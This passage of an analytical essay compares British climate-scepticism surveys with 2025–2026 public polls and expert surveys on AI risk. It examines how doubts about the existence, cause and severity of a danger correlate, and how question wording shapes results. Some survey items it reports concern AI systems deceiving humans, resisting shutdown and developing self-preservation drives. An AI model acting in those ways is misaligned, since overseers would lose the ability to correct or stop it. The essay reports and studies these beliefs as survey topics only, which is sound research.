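Part of the gradient should appear for AI too, because the severity claim implies the existence claim. If people's beliefs are consistent, doubt about severity must be at least as common as doubt about existence. Only a survey can show how large the gap is. The British climate numbers are a poor guide because the AI severity claim extends to human extinction, which is much harder to believe than that the seriousness of climate change has not been exaggerated. We can't deduce where doubt about attribution falls in the gradient, since a person can expect a catastrophe that starts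 with misuse.

The British figures are also old, and they do not show whether the same order holds in the 2020s or in other countries. Researchers still use similar categories. Fraser, Sharman and Nunn (2022), in *Associations of locus of control, information processing style and anti-reflexivity*, describe Australian scepticism as doubt about the reality of climate change, its causes, its impacts and the need for action. Doubt about the need for action is an addition to Rahmstorf's three categories.

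### How doubts can go together and still separate

People who expressed one doubt in 2010 were more likely to express others. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The belief that climate change is exaggerated correlated at 0.39 with denial that the climate was changing, 0.47 with uncertainty about whether it was, and 0.45 with the belief that the causes are natural. Answers about existence and cause were less closely related, at 0.24 to 0.29. Uncertainty about the effects was only weakly related to the other answers, at 0.07 to 0.19.

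If people had three distinct doubts in mind, two questions about the same doubt should correlate more strongly than questions about different doubts. The two questions about attribution did, at 0.48, but the two about impact did not, at only 0.19. Calling climate change "exaggerated" may therefore express general doubt more than a judgement about severity.

Poortinga and colleagues combined four of the questions into a scale, leaving out the yes-or-no question and the one about uncertain effects. The scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.72. Alpha measures how far a set of questions agree in ranking people. If the answers are standardised, it depends only on the number of questions k and their average correlation r:

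alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation here is 0.39, which gives an alpha of 4 × 0.39 / (1 + 3 × 0.39) = 0.72. Ten questions with the same average correlation would have an alpha of about 0.86, even though they would be no more closely related on average. At that correlation, answers to one question account for only about 15 per cent of the variation in answers to another. A high alpha for a scale of "AI scepticism" would likewise be weak evidence that people hold a single belief about AI.

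Poortinga and colleagues conclude that the public does not clearly distinguish between the doubts. Yet 31 per cent of those who accepted that the climate was changing still said its seriousness was exaggerated. Of the 40 per cent of all respondents who said this, about three in five accepted the change itself.

Both findings can be true because a correlation depends on how people rank in doubt, while a percentage depends on how much doubt it takes to give a particular answer. In a hypothetical group of 100 people ranked by doubt, the 15 most doubtful deny that the climate is changing, and the 40 most doubtful think its seriousness is exaggerated. Everyone who denies the change also thinks its seriousness is exaggerated, so the two doubts are as closely linked as they can be. But 25 of the 85 people who accept the change, or 29 per cent, think its seriousness is exaggerated too. This is close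 to the real figure of 31 per cent, whereas the figure would be 40 per cent if the doubts were unrelated.

Among real people who said the climate was not changing, only 76 per cent called the seriousness of climate change exaggerated, whereas everyone in that group would do so in the imaginary line. More surprisingly, 44 per cent of the group said human activity played at least a partial role in changing the climate, though some of them may have answered the question about causes hypothetically.

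The same arithmetic limits the correlation an AI survey can find. In the imaginary line, the correlation between the two yes-or-no doubts is only 0.51, even though they are as closely linked as possible. If 15 per cent of people doubted that AI is dangerous and 80 per cent doubted that it could be catastrophic, the correlation could be no higher than 0.21. A pollster might take such a low figure as evidence that the two beliefs have little to do with each other, even if everyone who doubted the danger also doubted the catastrophe.

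### Uncertainty transfer

Poortinga and colleagues suggest that the doubts may occur together because uncertainty about one aspect of climate change easily spreads to others. They call this "uncertainty transfer", a term from work that three of them later published as *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2012). The idea extends construal level theory, which holds that people represent an event in a similar way whether it is distant in time, in space, socially or in likelihood. Making an event seem more distant in one of these ways should make it seem more distant in the others. Laboratory experiments support this for psychological distance in general, but Spence and colleagues say its extension to kinds of climate uncertainty "remains to be tested".

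If they are right, being honest about one uncertainty could lead people to make poor inferences about other claims. A scientist who admits that local flood forecasts are uncertain might lead listeners to doubt that humans are warming the planet. Similarly, an AI researcher who admits that nobody can calculate the chance of extinction might lead listeners to doubt that current models can do any serious harm.

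Spence and colleagues analysed the same 2010 survey, so their results are not independent support. They looked for patterns in five of the questions and found a single common component, which accounted for 45 per cent of the variation. The question about uncertain effects fitted this component so poorly that they dropped it. This counts slightly against uncertainty transfer, because uncertainty about the effects was the most common kind, and if uncertainty spread easily, people who had it would probably doubt the other claims too.

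A correlation between two doubts cannot establish that doubt spread from one claim to the other. Even if one doubt influences the other, a single survey cannot establish which came first. A third factor may also produce both, an alternative that Spence and colleagues call a "common driving factor". For example, the public could consist of two camps of equal size. In one, 28 per cent deny that the climate is changing and 70 per cent call its seriousness exaggerated. In the other, the figures are 2 and 10 per cent. Within each camp, the two answers are unrelated. Across the whole public, 66 per cent of those who deny the change would still call its seriousness exaggerated, compared with 35 per cent of those who accept it. These figures are not far from the real 76 and 31 per cent, even though nobody's doubt in the example has spread from one claim to the other.

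There is some evidence for a common cause. Climate scepticism was higher among older people, Conservative voters and people with traditional values, and lower among people with environmental values. Poortinga and colleagues say the doubts may be linked because they have a basis in political ideology. Voting alone is probably too weak an influence to produce the whole pattern. After allowing for age, class and values, Conservative voters had about twice the odds of undecided voters of denying climate change, but the camps in the example differ far more than that. The question format may also contribute, since people who tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out would have called climate change both uncertain and exaggerated.

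An AI survey would have the same problem, with different possible common causes. For example, trust in technology companies might matter more than party. The differences between sceptics and believers may not be the same either. In the British data, climate sceptics were less certain of their views and had more mixed feelings than people who accepted climate change, but many people who believe that AI is dangerous probably have mixed feelings too.

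### Change between surveys

Repeated surveys are better evidence because they can at least show whether doubts rise together. *Scepticism and uncertainty about climate change* (Whitmarsh, 2011) compares postal surveys of the UK public from 2003 and 2008. The belief that claims about climate change are exaggerated doubled, while uncertainty about climate change barely changed. *Global warming cynicism rises in face of stronger evidence* (Connor, 2009) puts this rise at 15 to 29 per cent, and reports that about one in five people in both years were uncertain that climate change was really happening.

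It is unclear whether doubt about the cause or doubt about the effects doubled. Connor describes the exaggerated claims as claims about the cause, namely that human activities are changing the climate. Dacey (2009), in *Too hot to handle*, describes them as claims about the effects. In either case, one doubt doubled without an increase in doubt about existence, even though the two are closely linked at any one time.

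This is evidence against the idea that doubt spreads easily, but it is not decisive. The two surveys give totals for the public, so some people may have become more uncertain while others became less so. Coherent updating also would not predict much spread from doubt about severity to doubt about existence. In the worked model, learning for certain that there would be no catastrophe lowered belief in the existence claim only from 0.60 to 0.57. Similarly, more people could come to believe that the danger from AI is overhyped without fewer people thinking there is a danger.

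Doubt about existence did rise in the other pair of surveys, from 4 per cent in 2005 to 15 per cent in 2010. The questions were different from Whitmarsh's, but the leaked emails may also help explain the rise, because her second survey came before them and the 2010 survey came after. If the emails damaged trust in climate scientists, people may have doubted everything those scientists said, including that the climate was changing. But Capstick and Pidgeon list other explanations researchers have proposed for falling acceptance in these years, including the economic downturn, campaigning by partisan groups and cold weather. A scandal at an AI company could reduce belief in its warnings in the same way, and pollsters would find it just as hard to isolate the cause.

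### Doubt about the science and about the response

Capstick and Pidgeon's analysis is the best British evidence that doubt about severity is separate from the other doubts. Neither of its two statements about severity grouped with the doubts about the science. The statement that the effects will be catastrophic was most closely related to a few pessimistic statements about human nature, such as that people are too selfish to act. The statement that people will cope had no clear relation to any group. Two statements are limited evidence, but they are a reason for AI surveys to measure beliefs about severity separately rather than as part of a general scale.

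Some response doubts were much more common than others. Only 13 per cent saw no point in acting because nobody else was, while 35 per cent thought climate change was so complicated that politicians could do very little about it. The second statement would need little rewording to apply to AI. The analysis separated response scepticism from epistemic scepticism, but an individualistic outlook predicted both, so doubts that look distinct may share a source.

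The discussion groups are more informative about reasoning because participants explained their views. One man accepted that climate change was happening but not that it was "quite as disastrous" as some people suggest. Another participant compared the changing climate to a person growing older, which was "just natural". Capstick and Pidgeon observe that such arguments make climate change seem normal and so no particular cause for concern. This reasoning draws a conclusion about severity from a claim about cause, which is a mistake because natural changes can do great harm.

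After the leaked emails, a third participant said of the people supplying the facts, "I can't trust them, whatever they say". This is the trust route from the theory, in which distrust of a source extends to all its claims. But none of these remarks proves that a belief changed. Participants often brought up natural causes in reply to somebody who had just said that climate change was important, and a person who was already unconcerned could have chosen that argument to justify their lack of concern.

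## Public surveys on AI risk

Poortinga and colleagues could compare three kinds of climate doubt because they asked the same people about all of them. No pollster seems to have done this for the three AI claims. Pollsters have asked Americans about the danger of AI, where that danger comes from and how bad it could be, but mostly in separate surveys, and their questions were often about worry or policy instead of belief.

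Four American polls from autumn 2026 are the most useful. AI was in the news because a researcher had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the technology could kill everyone, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. From 13 to 15 September, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico, asking how likely AI is to destroy humanity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) give the answers by how people voted in 2024. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 people from 16 to 18 September. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* covers the fourth poll, by the Associated Press and the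 research centre NORC.

An older survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, comes closest to the existence claim.

| Claim | Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Future of Life Institute | Significant harm to humanity if developers lack proper safeguards | Half think it very likely |
| Attribution | CBS News/YouGov | Harm by AI acting on its own; harm by people using AI | Most worry about the first, more about the second |
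| Attribution | Quinnipiac University Poll | Which is more concerning | People using AI 52%, autonomous agents 33% |
| Severity | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern about human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35% |
| Severity | Politico | Risk that AI destroys humanity | At least moderate 63% |
| None (response) | AP-NORC | Pace of AI development | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

The AP-NORC questions are about what should happen. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Someone could say this because they expect a catastrophe, or because they think a catastrophe is unlikely but see human control as a sensible precaution.

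Even the Future of Life Institute's question measures the existence claim only for AI without good safeguards. A person who expects developers to install those safeguards can call harm without them very likely and still expect no harm. The same survey tested what people knew about AI's abilities, including whether it can deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. People with high scores were more likely to consider the risks a good reason not to develop advanced AI. This is the closest comparison between beliefs about what AI systems do and beliefs about danger. However, the result may be partly circular, since a worried person who guesses that AI can do every alarming thing on the list will score well on those questions.

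### Concern is not probability

Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Seventy-three per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned, 14 per cent were not so concerned and 11 per cent were not concerned at all.

Concern depends on both how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is. A parent can be very concerned about a 1 per cent chance that a child's illness is serious, and someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 1 per cent could reasonably be very concerned too. The wording "could potentially threaten" is also easy to agree with, because a threat to survival may never materialise.

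In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article for the statistics site Our World in Data, Roser (2026) restates the result as 73 per cent who "believe there is a risk" to humanity's survival. People who are concerned about a risk presumably believe it exists, but many of the others may believe in it too and think it too small or too distant to worry about. The answers don't show how many people believe in the risk or how large they think it is.

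Politico's graded question is closer to a probability. *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, a report on the poll by the Russian news agency Interfax, gives the full distribution: 17 per cent were almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk, 26 per cent a moderate risk, 15 per cent a very small risk and 7 per cent none, while 15 per cent gave no answer.

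How many people doubt the severity claim, at least as regards extinction? It depends on where one draws the line:

| Who counts as a doubter | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| People who see no risk | 7% |
| Also people who see a very small risk | 22% |
| Also people who gave no answer | 37% |
| Also people who see a moderate risk | 63% |
| Also people who see a significant risk | 83% |

By coincidence, 63 per cent is also the share who see at least a moderate risk, so the same figure could support two opposite headlines. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63 per cent say AI "could destroy humanity one day". Taken literally, "could" should also include the people who see a very small risk, which would raise the figure to 78 per cent.

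Few respondents in this poll rejected the extinction risk outright. But someone who sees a moderate risk is better described as uncertain about extinction than as believing in it, and "moderate" may mean 5 per cent to one person and 40 per cent to another. News reports also describe the strongest answer differently. Blaze Media describes the 17 per cent who chose it as believing that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, whereas Landymore describes them as almost certain that it *could*, which is a much weaker belief.

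Another reason for caution about the 17 per cent is that Politico's poll was online, and its respondents may have come from an opt-in panel, which anyone can join. Roser leaves out polls of such panels because they can badly overstate unusual opinions. In his example, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed in an opt-in poll that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3 per cent when Pew Research Center asked a panel it had recruited at random. Politico's poll isn't one of the five that Roser uses, and if it was opt-in, the share who are nearly certain of extinction could be much too high.

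### Misuse and AI acting on its own

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents. Another 12 per cent gave no opinion, and 2 per cent volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity.

The 33 per cent are the closest to accepting the attribution claim, but the 52 per cent did not necessarily reject it, because they said only which danger worried them more. When CBS News and YouGov asked about each danger separately, most Americans worried that AI models would harm people on their own, and a larger share worried about people using the models to do harm, so many evidently fear both.

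Unlike the British climate survey, Quinnipiac reported no middle answer. A better question would let people rate each source of danger, as CBS News and YouGov did, and would include developers. Some people may mainly blame companies that test or release systems carelessly, which is neither misuse by a user nor a system acting alone. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Many Americans also think foreign governments could use AI to harm people, according to CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms*.

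Quinnipiac asked the same people its survival question and its question about agents, but its release reports each result separately. Since 73 per cent were concerned about survival and only 33 per cent worried more about autonomous agents, at least 40 per cent of all respondents were concerned about survival without choosing agents as the greater worry. People can therefore fear the worst outcome without thinking that AI acting alone is the main danger. In the worked model, these people would resemble someone who gives catastrophe a fairly high probability even when the danger comes from users or set-ups. Learning that a person caused an incident might not reassure them much.

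### What a middle answer changes

Roser compares five 2026 surveys of random samples of Americans. In each survey, more people viewed AI negatively than positively, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the answer options offered.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) offered no middle answer, and 55 per cent of respondents said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34 per cent said more good than harm. Gallup (2026) let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. That option drew 52 per cent, and only 9 per cent said AI does more good. The middle answer probably explains most of the difference between 34 and 9 per cent, but it may not explain all of it, because the surveys also differed in their exact wording, their dates and whether people answered by phone or online.

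Pew Research Center lets respondents give a middle answer, that they are equally concerned and excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In June 2026, 37 per cent chose this answer, 52 per cent were more concerned and 9 per cent were more excited. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by nearly six to one, compared with about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's March poll.

Some people who choose "equally concerned and excited" feel strongly both ways, but others may be only mildly interested in AI and mildly worried by it. None of these answers shows whether a person accepts the existence claim. For example, a doctor who expects AI to save far more lives than it takes can still believe it poses a real danger of serious harm.

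Policy questions have the same problem. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four answers. Only 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent chose to slow down. Many people who support a pause might prefer a slowdown if offered one.

### Sixteen concerns and one factor

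If people believe or doubt claims about AI's dangers as a group, those who worry more about one danger should also worry more about the others. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a test of this by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning. In October 2025, researchers recruited 403 people in the United States online and asked how concerned they were about 16 possible problems, including low-quality AI content, job losses, romantic relationships with chatbots, armed drones, superintelligence and the suffering of AI systems. Participants rated each on a five-point scale from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned".

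All the correlations between concerns were positive, and they averaged 0.48. The researchers used factor analysis, a method for finding a few unobserved variables that could account for the correlations among many answers. One factor was much stronger than the rest and accounted for about half of the variance. Travis M. infers that people have an overall level of concern about AI.

He presents the factor and the correlations as two separate tests, but they are very nearly the same fact. If k standardised answers all correlate with each other at r, the largest single component accounts for this share of their variance:

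(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k = (1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16 = 0.51

Spence and colleagues found that one component accounted for 45 per cent of the variance in five climate questions, which by the same formula corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.31. The AI concerns were therefore more closely related than the climate doubts. The difference is larger than the figures of 50 and 45 per cent suggest, because one component tends to account for a larger share when there are fewer questions, and the climate analysis had fewer.

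The factor may reflect either one belief or a habit of answering. Suppose people's 16 opinions are unrelated, but some people tend to pick high numbers on any scale and others tend to pick low ones. If this tendency accounts for 48 per cent of the variance in each answer, every pair of answers will correlate at 0.48, and factor analysis will find the same single factor.

It would be surprising if a habit of choosing high numbers explained the whole result, but it could easily explain part of it. The questions came one after another and used the same scale, on which a higher number always meant more concern. The correlations were positive even between concerns with little in common. For example, it isn't obvious why someone who worries that AI systems suffer would also worry about students passing off AI essays as their own, unless that person worries a lot about most things or tends to choose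 high numbers.

Other results from the study are evidence that people were not just giving every question the same answer out of habit. When researchers asked about AI's effects on society and on participants' own lives, 43 per cent were more concerned about society and 2.4 per cent about themselves. More conservative participants were slightly less concerned about inequality and discrimination (correlations of −0.22 and −0.16), but political views had no clear relation to the other 14 concerns.

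People rated some problems much higher than others, with misinformation highest and AI suffering lowest. These differences don't rule out an answering habit as the explanation for the factor, because people with exactly the same habit could still agree on that order. A better test would add questions on the same scale about topics such as road accidents and food prices. If those answers correlated with the AI concerns almost as strongly as the AI concerns did with each other, the factor would have little to do with AI.

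Even if the factor is real, it may not be a belief. Travis M. offers two explanations for the low concern about AI suffering: people may think it improbable, or they may think it wouldn't matter morally. A scale of concern can't distinguish between these explanations. The 16 problems are also mostly different kinds of harm, so the study measures how broadly people worry rather than how well belief in the existence claim predicts belief in the other two.

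The order of the concerns agrees with the polls on attribution. The top three were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, which are mainly things people do with AI. Participants were clearly more concerned about these than about superintelligence.

### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

A person can also reject a warning about AI without rejecting any of the three claims. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement saying that preventing human extinction by AI should be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59 per cent of Americans agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers. About 31 per cent of this sample disagreed, and the researchers sorted their reasons into themes. Some people gave more than one.

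Of those who disagreed, 36 per cent said that other problems were more important, which was the most common reason. Another 23 per cent said that AI would not cause extinction, and 22 per cent said that it was not a threat yet. Only 5 per cent said AI was incapable of causing harm, for instance because it has no emotions. Two people objected that AI has no body, an objection that Yampolskiy answers.

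About 11 per cent of the whole sample ranked other problems higher, and about 7 per cent denied that AI would cause extinction. Counting the whole 31 per cent as sceptics about extinction would therefore greatly overestimate how many people gave that as their reason. Someone who ranks nuclear war above AI may think both could kill everyone. The people who said "not yet" doubted the timing, and some of them could have changed their minds by 2026 without changing their view of what a sufficiently advanced system could do.

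The statement named pandemics and nuclear war, which probably encouraged the most common answer. Many people also brought up climate change, which the statement didn't mention. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43 against 28 per cent), but the researchers had not predicted this difference and wanted a larger study to confirm it. They also warned that people may not know why they hold an opinion and may make up a reason when asked.

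### Party and AI concern

In 2025, some evidence suggested that opinion on AI in the United States did not divide along party lines, unlike opinion on climate, which has long done so. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* summarises a paper in *PNAS Nexus* by the communication researcher Dror Walter and colleagues, who surveyed a national sample about scientists in general, climate scientists and AI scientists. People viewed AI scientists most negatively, but these views were less politically polarised than views of the other two groups. Walter concluded that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". The Clearer Thinking researchers also found that political views did not predict people's overall concern.

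The longer record in Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) makes these findings look like an accident of timing, at least in part. These are the shares who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

| Year | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 45% |
| 2022 | 38% | 31% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% | 59% |
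| 2024 | 51% | 46% | 55% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 2026 | 52% | 56% | 49% |

Republicans were the more worried party until 2024, and the two parties were level in 2025, the year of the Clearer Thinking study. Data from that year alone would show no partisan difference, although the level of worry was changing in both parties. The national figure doesn't show these changes either, since it was 52 per cent in both 2023 and 2026.

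Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a similar reversal. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans, while overall confidence barely changed.

The size of the party difference in 2026 depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) has one of the largest differences. The Politico figures in the table compare people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 with people who voted for Donald Trump.

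| Answer | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| AI is almost certain to destroy humanity (Politico) | 17% | 17% |
| The risk of this is at least moderate (Politico) | 70% | 60% |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% |
| AI needs strict regulation (Rutgers) | 62% | 57% |
| Developers should pause (Politico) | 58% | 44% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | About 75% | About 50% |

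Republicans and Democrats hold similar views on the risk of human extinction from AI. A majority of Trump voters see at least a moderate risk, even though Trump has opposed slowing AI down. The Annenberg Public Policy Center still called concern about AI bipartisan in the summer of 2026, which seems right for concern about extinction.

Partisan differences over the pace of development are larger. This pattern fits solution aversion only loosely, because if Republicans doubted the danger out of dislike for government action, fewer of them would probably want strict regulation, yet 57 per cent do. They may object specifically to a slowdown, perhaps because the president does or because they worry about China. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competing with other countries highly important.

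Concern about the environment could bring AI and climate politics closer together. Common Dreams quotes another Associated Press poll from September, in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. About 4 in 10 Republicans were highly concerned. People who already disagree about climate change may come to disagree about data centres for the same reasons, but worry about water and electricity use is different from worry about what AI systems might do.

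Distrust also works differently for climate change and AI. Someone who distrusts climate scientists has a reason to doubt that the planet is in danger. But Walter and colleagues found that people viewed AI scientists negatively mainly because they believed AI research was having unintended consequences, which is a reason to think AI is dangerous. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73 per cent were concerned about human survival, so at least 47 per cent must have been both distrustful and concerned. Some people's distrust does lead them to doubt the danger. In Politico's poll, 26 per cent dismissed AI leaders' warnings about extinction as marketing. Still, the climate finding that distrust of scientists goes with doubt about the danger should not be applied to AI without checking which kind of distrust people have.

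Comparing polls by ideology also gives a rough check on whether different worries about AI rise and fall together. According to Pew Research Center, the share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 45 to 63 per cent between 2023 and 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a similar rise in liberals' concern that AI will end humanity, from 42 to 61 per cent. Among conservative Republicans, Pew's measure of concern fell by 14 points, but conservatives' concern about the end of humanity hardly changed in YouGov's polls, from 45 to 44 per cent.

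If a single attitude to AI determined people's answers to every question, conservatives' fear of extinction should have fallen along with their general concern. The comparison is imperfect, because the two organisations used different samples and not all conservatives are Republicans. Pew also asks people to weigh concern against excitement, so conservatives may have become more excited about AI without becoming less afraid of it.

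## Surveys and structured debates among experts

One would expect AI experts to separate the three claims more carefully than the public does, since they know more about how AI systems work. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 experts on nine statements about AI risk. ("P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mainly researchers who had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10 per cent responded. Most of the AI safety researchers who responded came from the Cambridge fellowship that Field was on.

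Field based the statements on 42 interviews in which AI experts responded to arguments about existential risk, and grouped the statements under headings from Yampolskiy's catalogue. Participants rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The last three columns give each group's average rating.

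| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
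| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The averages for safety researchers and industry seem to come from only seven and 14 people, respectively, since the figures are all multiples of 1/7 for the first group and 1/14 for the second.

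### Concerned about a risk they call overstated

Seventy-seven per cent of participants said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent said those risks are overstated. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both statements.

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent can think that a colleague who says 50 per cent is overstating it, and also think that 2 per cent is far too high to ignore. Agreeing that the risk is "overstated" doesn't reveal how large a person thinks it is, because the term is relative to what other people say about the risk. The other statement is about what researchers ought to do. Together, the responses to the two statements are good evidence that people can doubt the severity claim, at least as they usually hear it, without dismissing the danger, but they don't cleanly measure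 belief in either claim.

By the same arithmetic, at least 19 per cent agreed both that AGI is too far away to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Some may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one participant answered that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another pointed to slow damage to society, such as fake news and inequality, rather than rogue AI. Both accept that AI is dangerous but doubt the attribution claim.

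### Two clusters of belief

Field found two clusters of answers that tended to go together. In the first, which Field calls the "AI as controllable tool" perspective, experts who expected future AIs to be tools without goals were more likely to say that people can turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", experts who believed that self-preservation drives will emerge were more likely to say that researchers should be concerned.

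Field describes the clusters as two distinct world views, which is more than the data support. The clusters group statements rather than experts, and could appear even if experts were spread evenly between the two extremes. His diagram includes only the statements with the strongest correlations, and the cut-off was 0.25, at which one answer accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in another. A tendency to agree with any statement, which may have affected the climate answers, could also have strengthened the correlations within each cluster.

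On average, safety researchers expected self-preservation drives only about 0.4 of a point more than the others did. The groups differed by at least 1.4 points on whether people can always turn AIs off, and by at least 1.7 on whether the risks are overstated. These averages come from only seven people, but they suggest that the experts disagree less about whether AI systems will have dangerous drives than about whether people can contain them. Most of the disagreement would then be about the severity claim.

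Beliefs also varied with when, if ever, experts wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated it 1.8. Believing that people can control AI is a good reason to want AGI sooner, but the pattern could also come from motivated reasoning by people who already want it.

### Expecting benefits and fearing extinction

The AI Impacts survey of 2023 is much larger and shows more directly how one group can be both optimistic and afraid. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). About 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

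Multiplying the two figures shows that about 33 per cent of all these researchers expected AI to turn out well on balance but also saw a chance of disaster that most people would not accept in an aircraft. Across the whole sample, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question.

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios, judging separately how likely, risky and beneficial each one was, and how good or bad it was overall.

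The academic experts rated the scenarios as more likely than the public did, but also as less risky, more beneficial and better overall, so their lower fear of AI doesn't come from thinking it can do less. In Field's survey, by contrast, the safety researchers were the most convinced that existing methods can produce AGI, and also the most worried. Expecting AI to be very capable evidently goes with fear in some experts and confidence in others, so evidence that AI is becoming more capable need not make someone more afraid of it.

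Experts also gave risk less weight, relative to benefit, when judging a scenario overall. Suppose two people both rate a scenario's benefit at 60 and its risk at 40. One subtracts the whole risk from the benefit and gets 20, while the other subtracts half the risk and gets 40. They agree about the danger but not about how welcome the development is. If people do combine their judgements this way, raising the risk rating to 60 would lower the first person's overall rating by 20 points and the second's by 10. An expert could therefore accept new evidence of danger and barely change their overall opinion of AI.

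Respondents who rate AI's risk and usefulness separately may still let one judgement influence the other. Brauner and colleagues note that in studies of other technologies, people tend to see the useful ones as safer, so a general liking for AI could raise ratings of its usefulness and lower ratings of its risk. The results for individual scenarios are also less precise than the totals, because each of the 119 experts rated 15 scenarios and only about 25 experts rated any one of them. The two groups gave similar ratings to AI making medical diagnoses and to its criminal use, but differed over AI deciding legal cases and making political decisions.

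### Familiarity with safety research

Field attributes much of the doubt to experts not having read the safety literature. He asked how well they knew four terms from it, including "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people) and "instrumental convergence" (the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue similar subgoals, such as staying switched on). Only 23 per cent knew the first term well or fairly well, and 21 per cent the second. Field's abstract says that 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his results 37 per cent knew at least a little about it.

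Experts who knew AI safety terms were less sceptical about AI risk. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. Of those familiar with it, 29 per cent expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent (three or four people) said we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

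Field suggests that scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with the AI safety literature than from disagreement with it. But researchers' views could just as easily determine how familiar they become with it. Those who fear AI have a reason to read about AI safety, and those who find the basic argument weak have little reason to learn its vocabulary.

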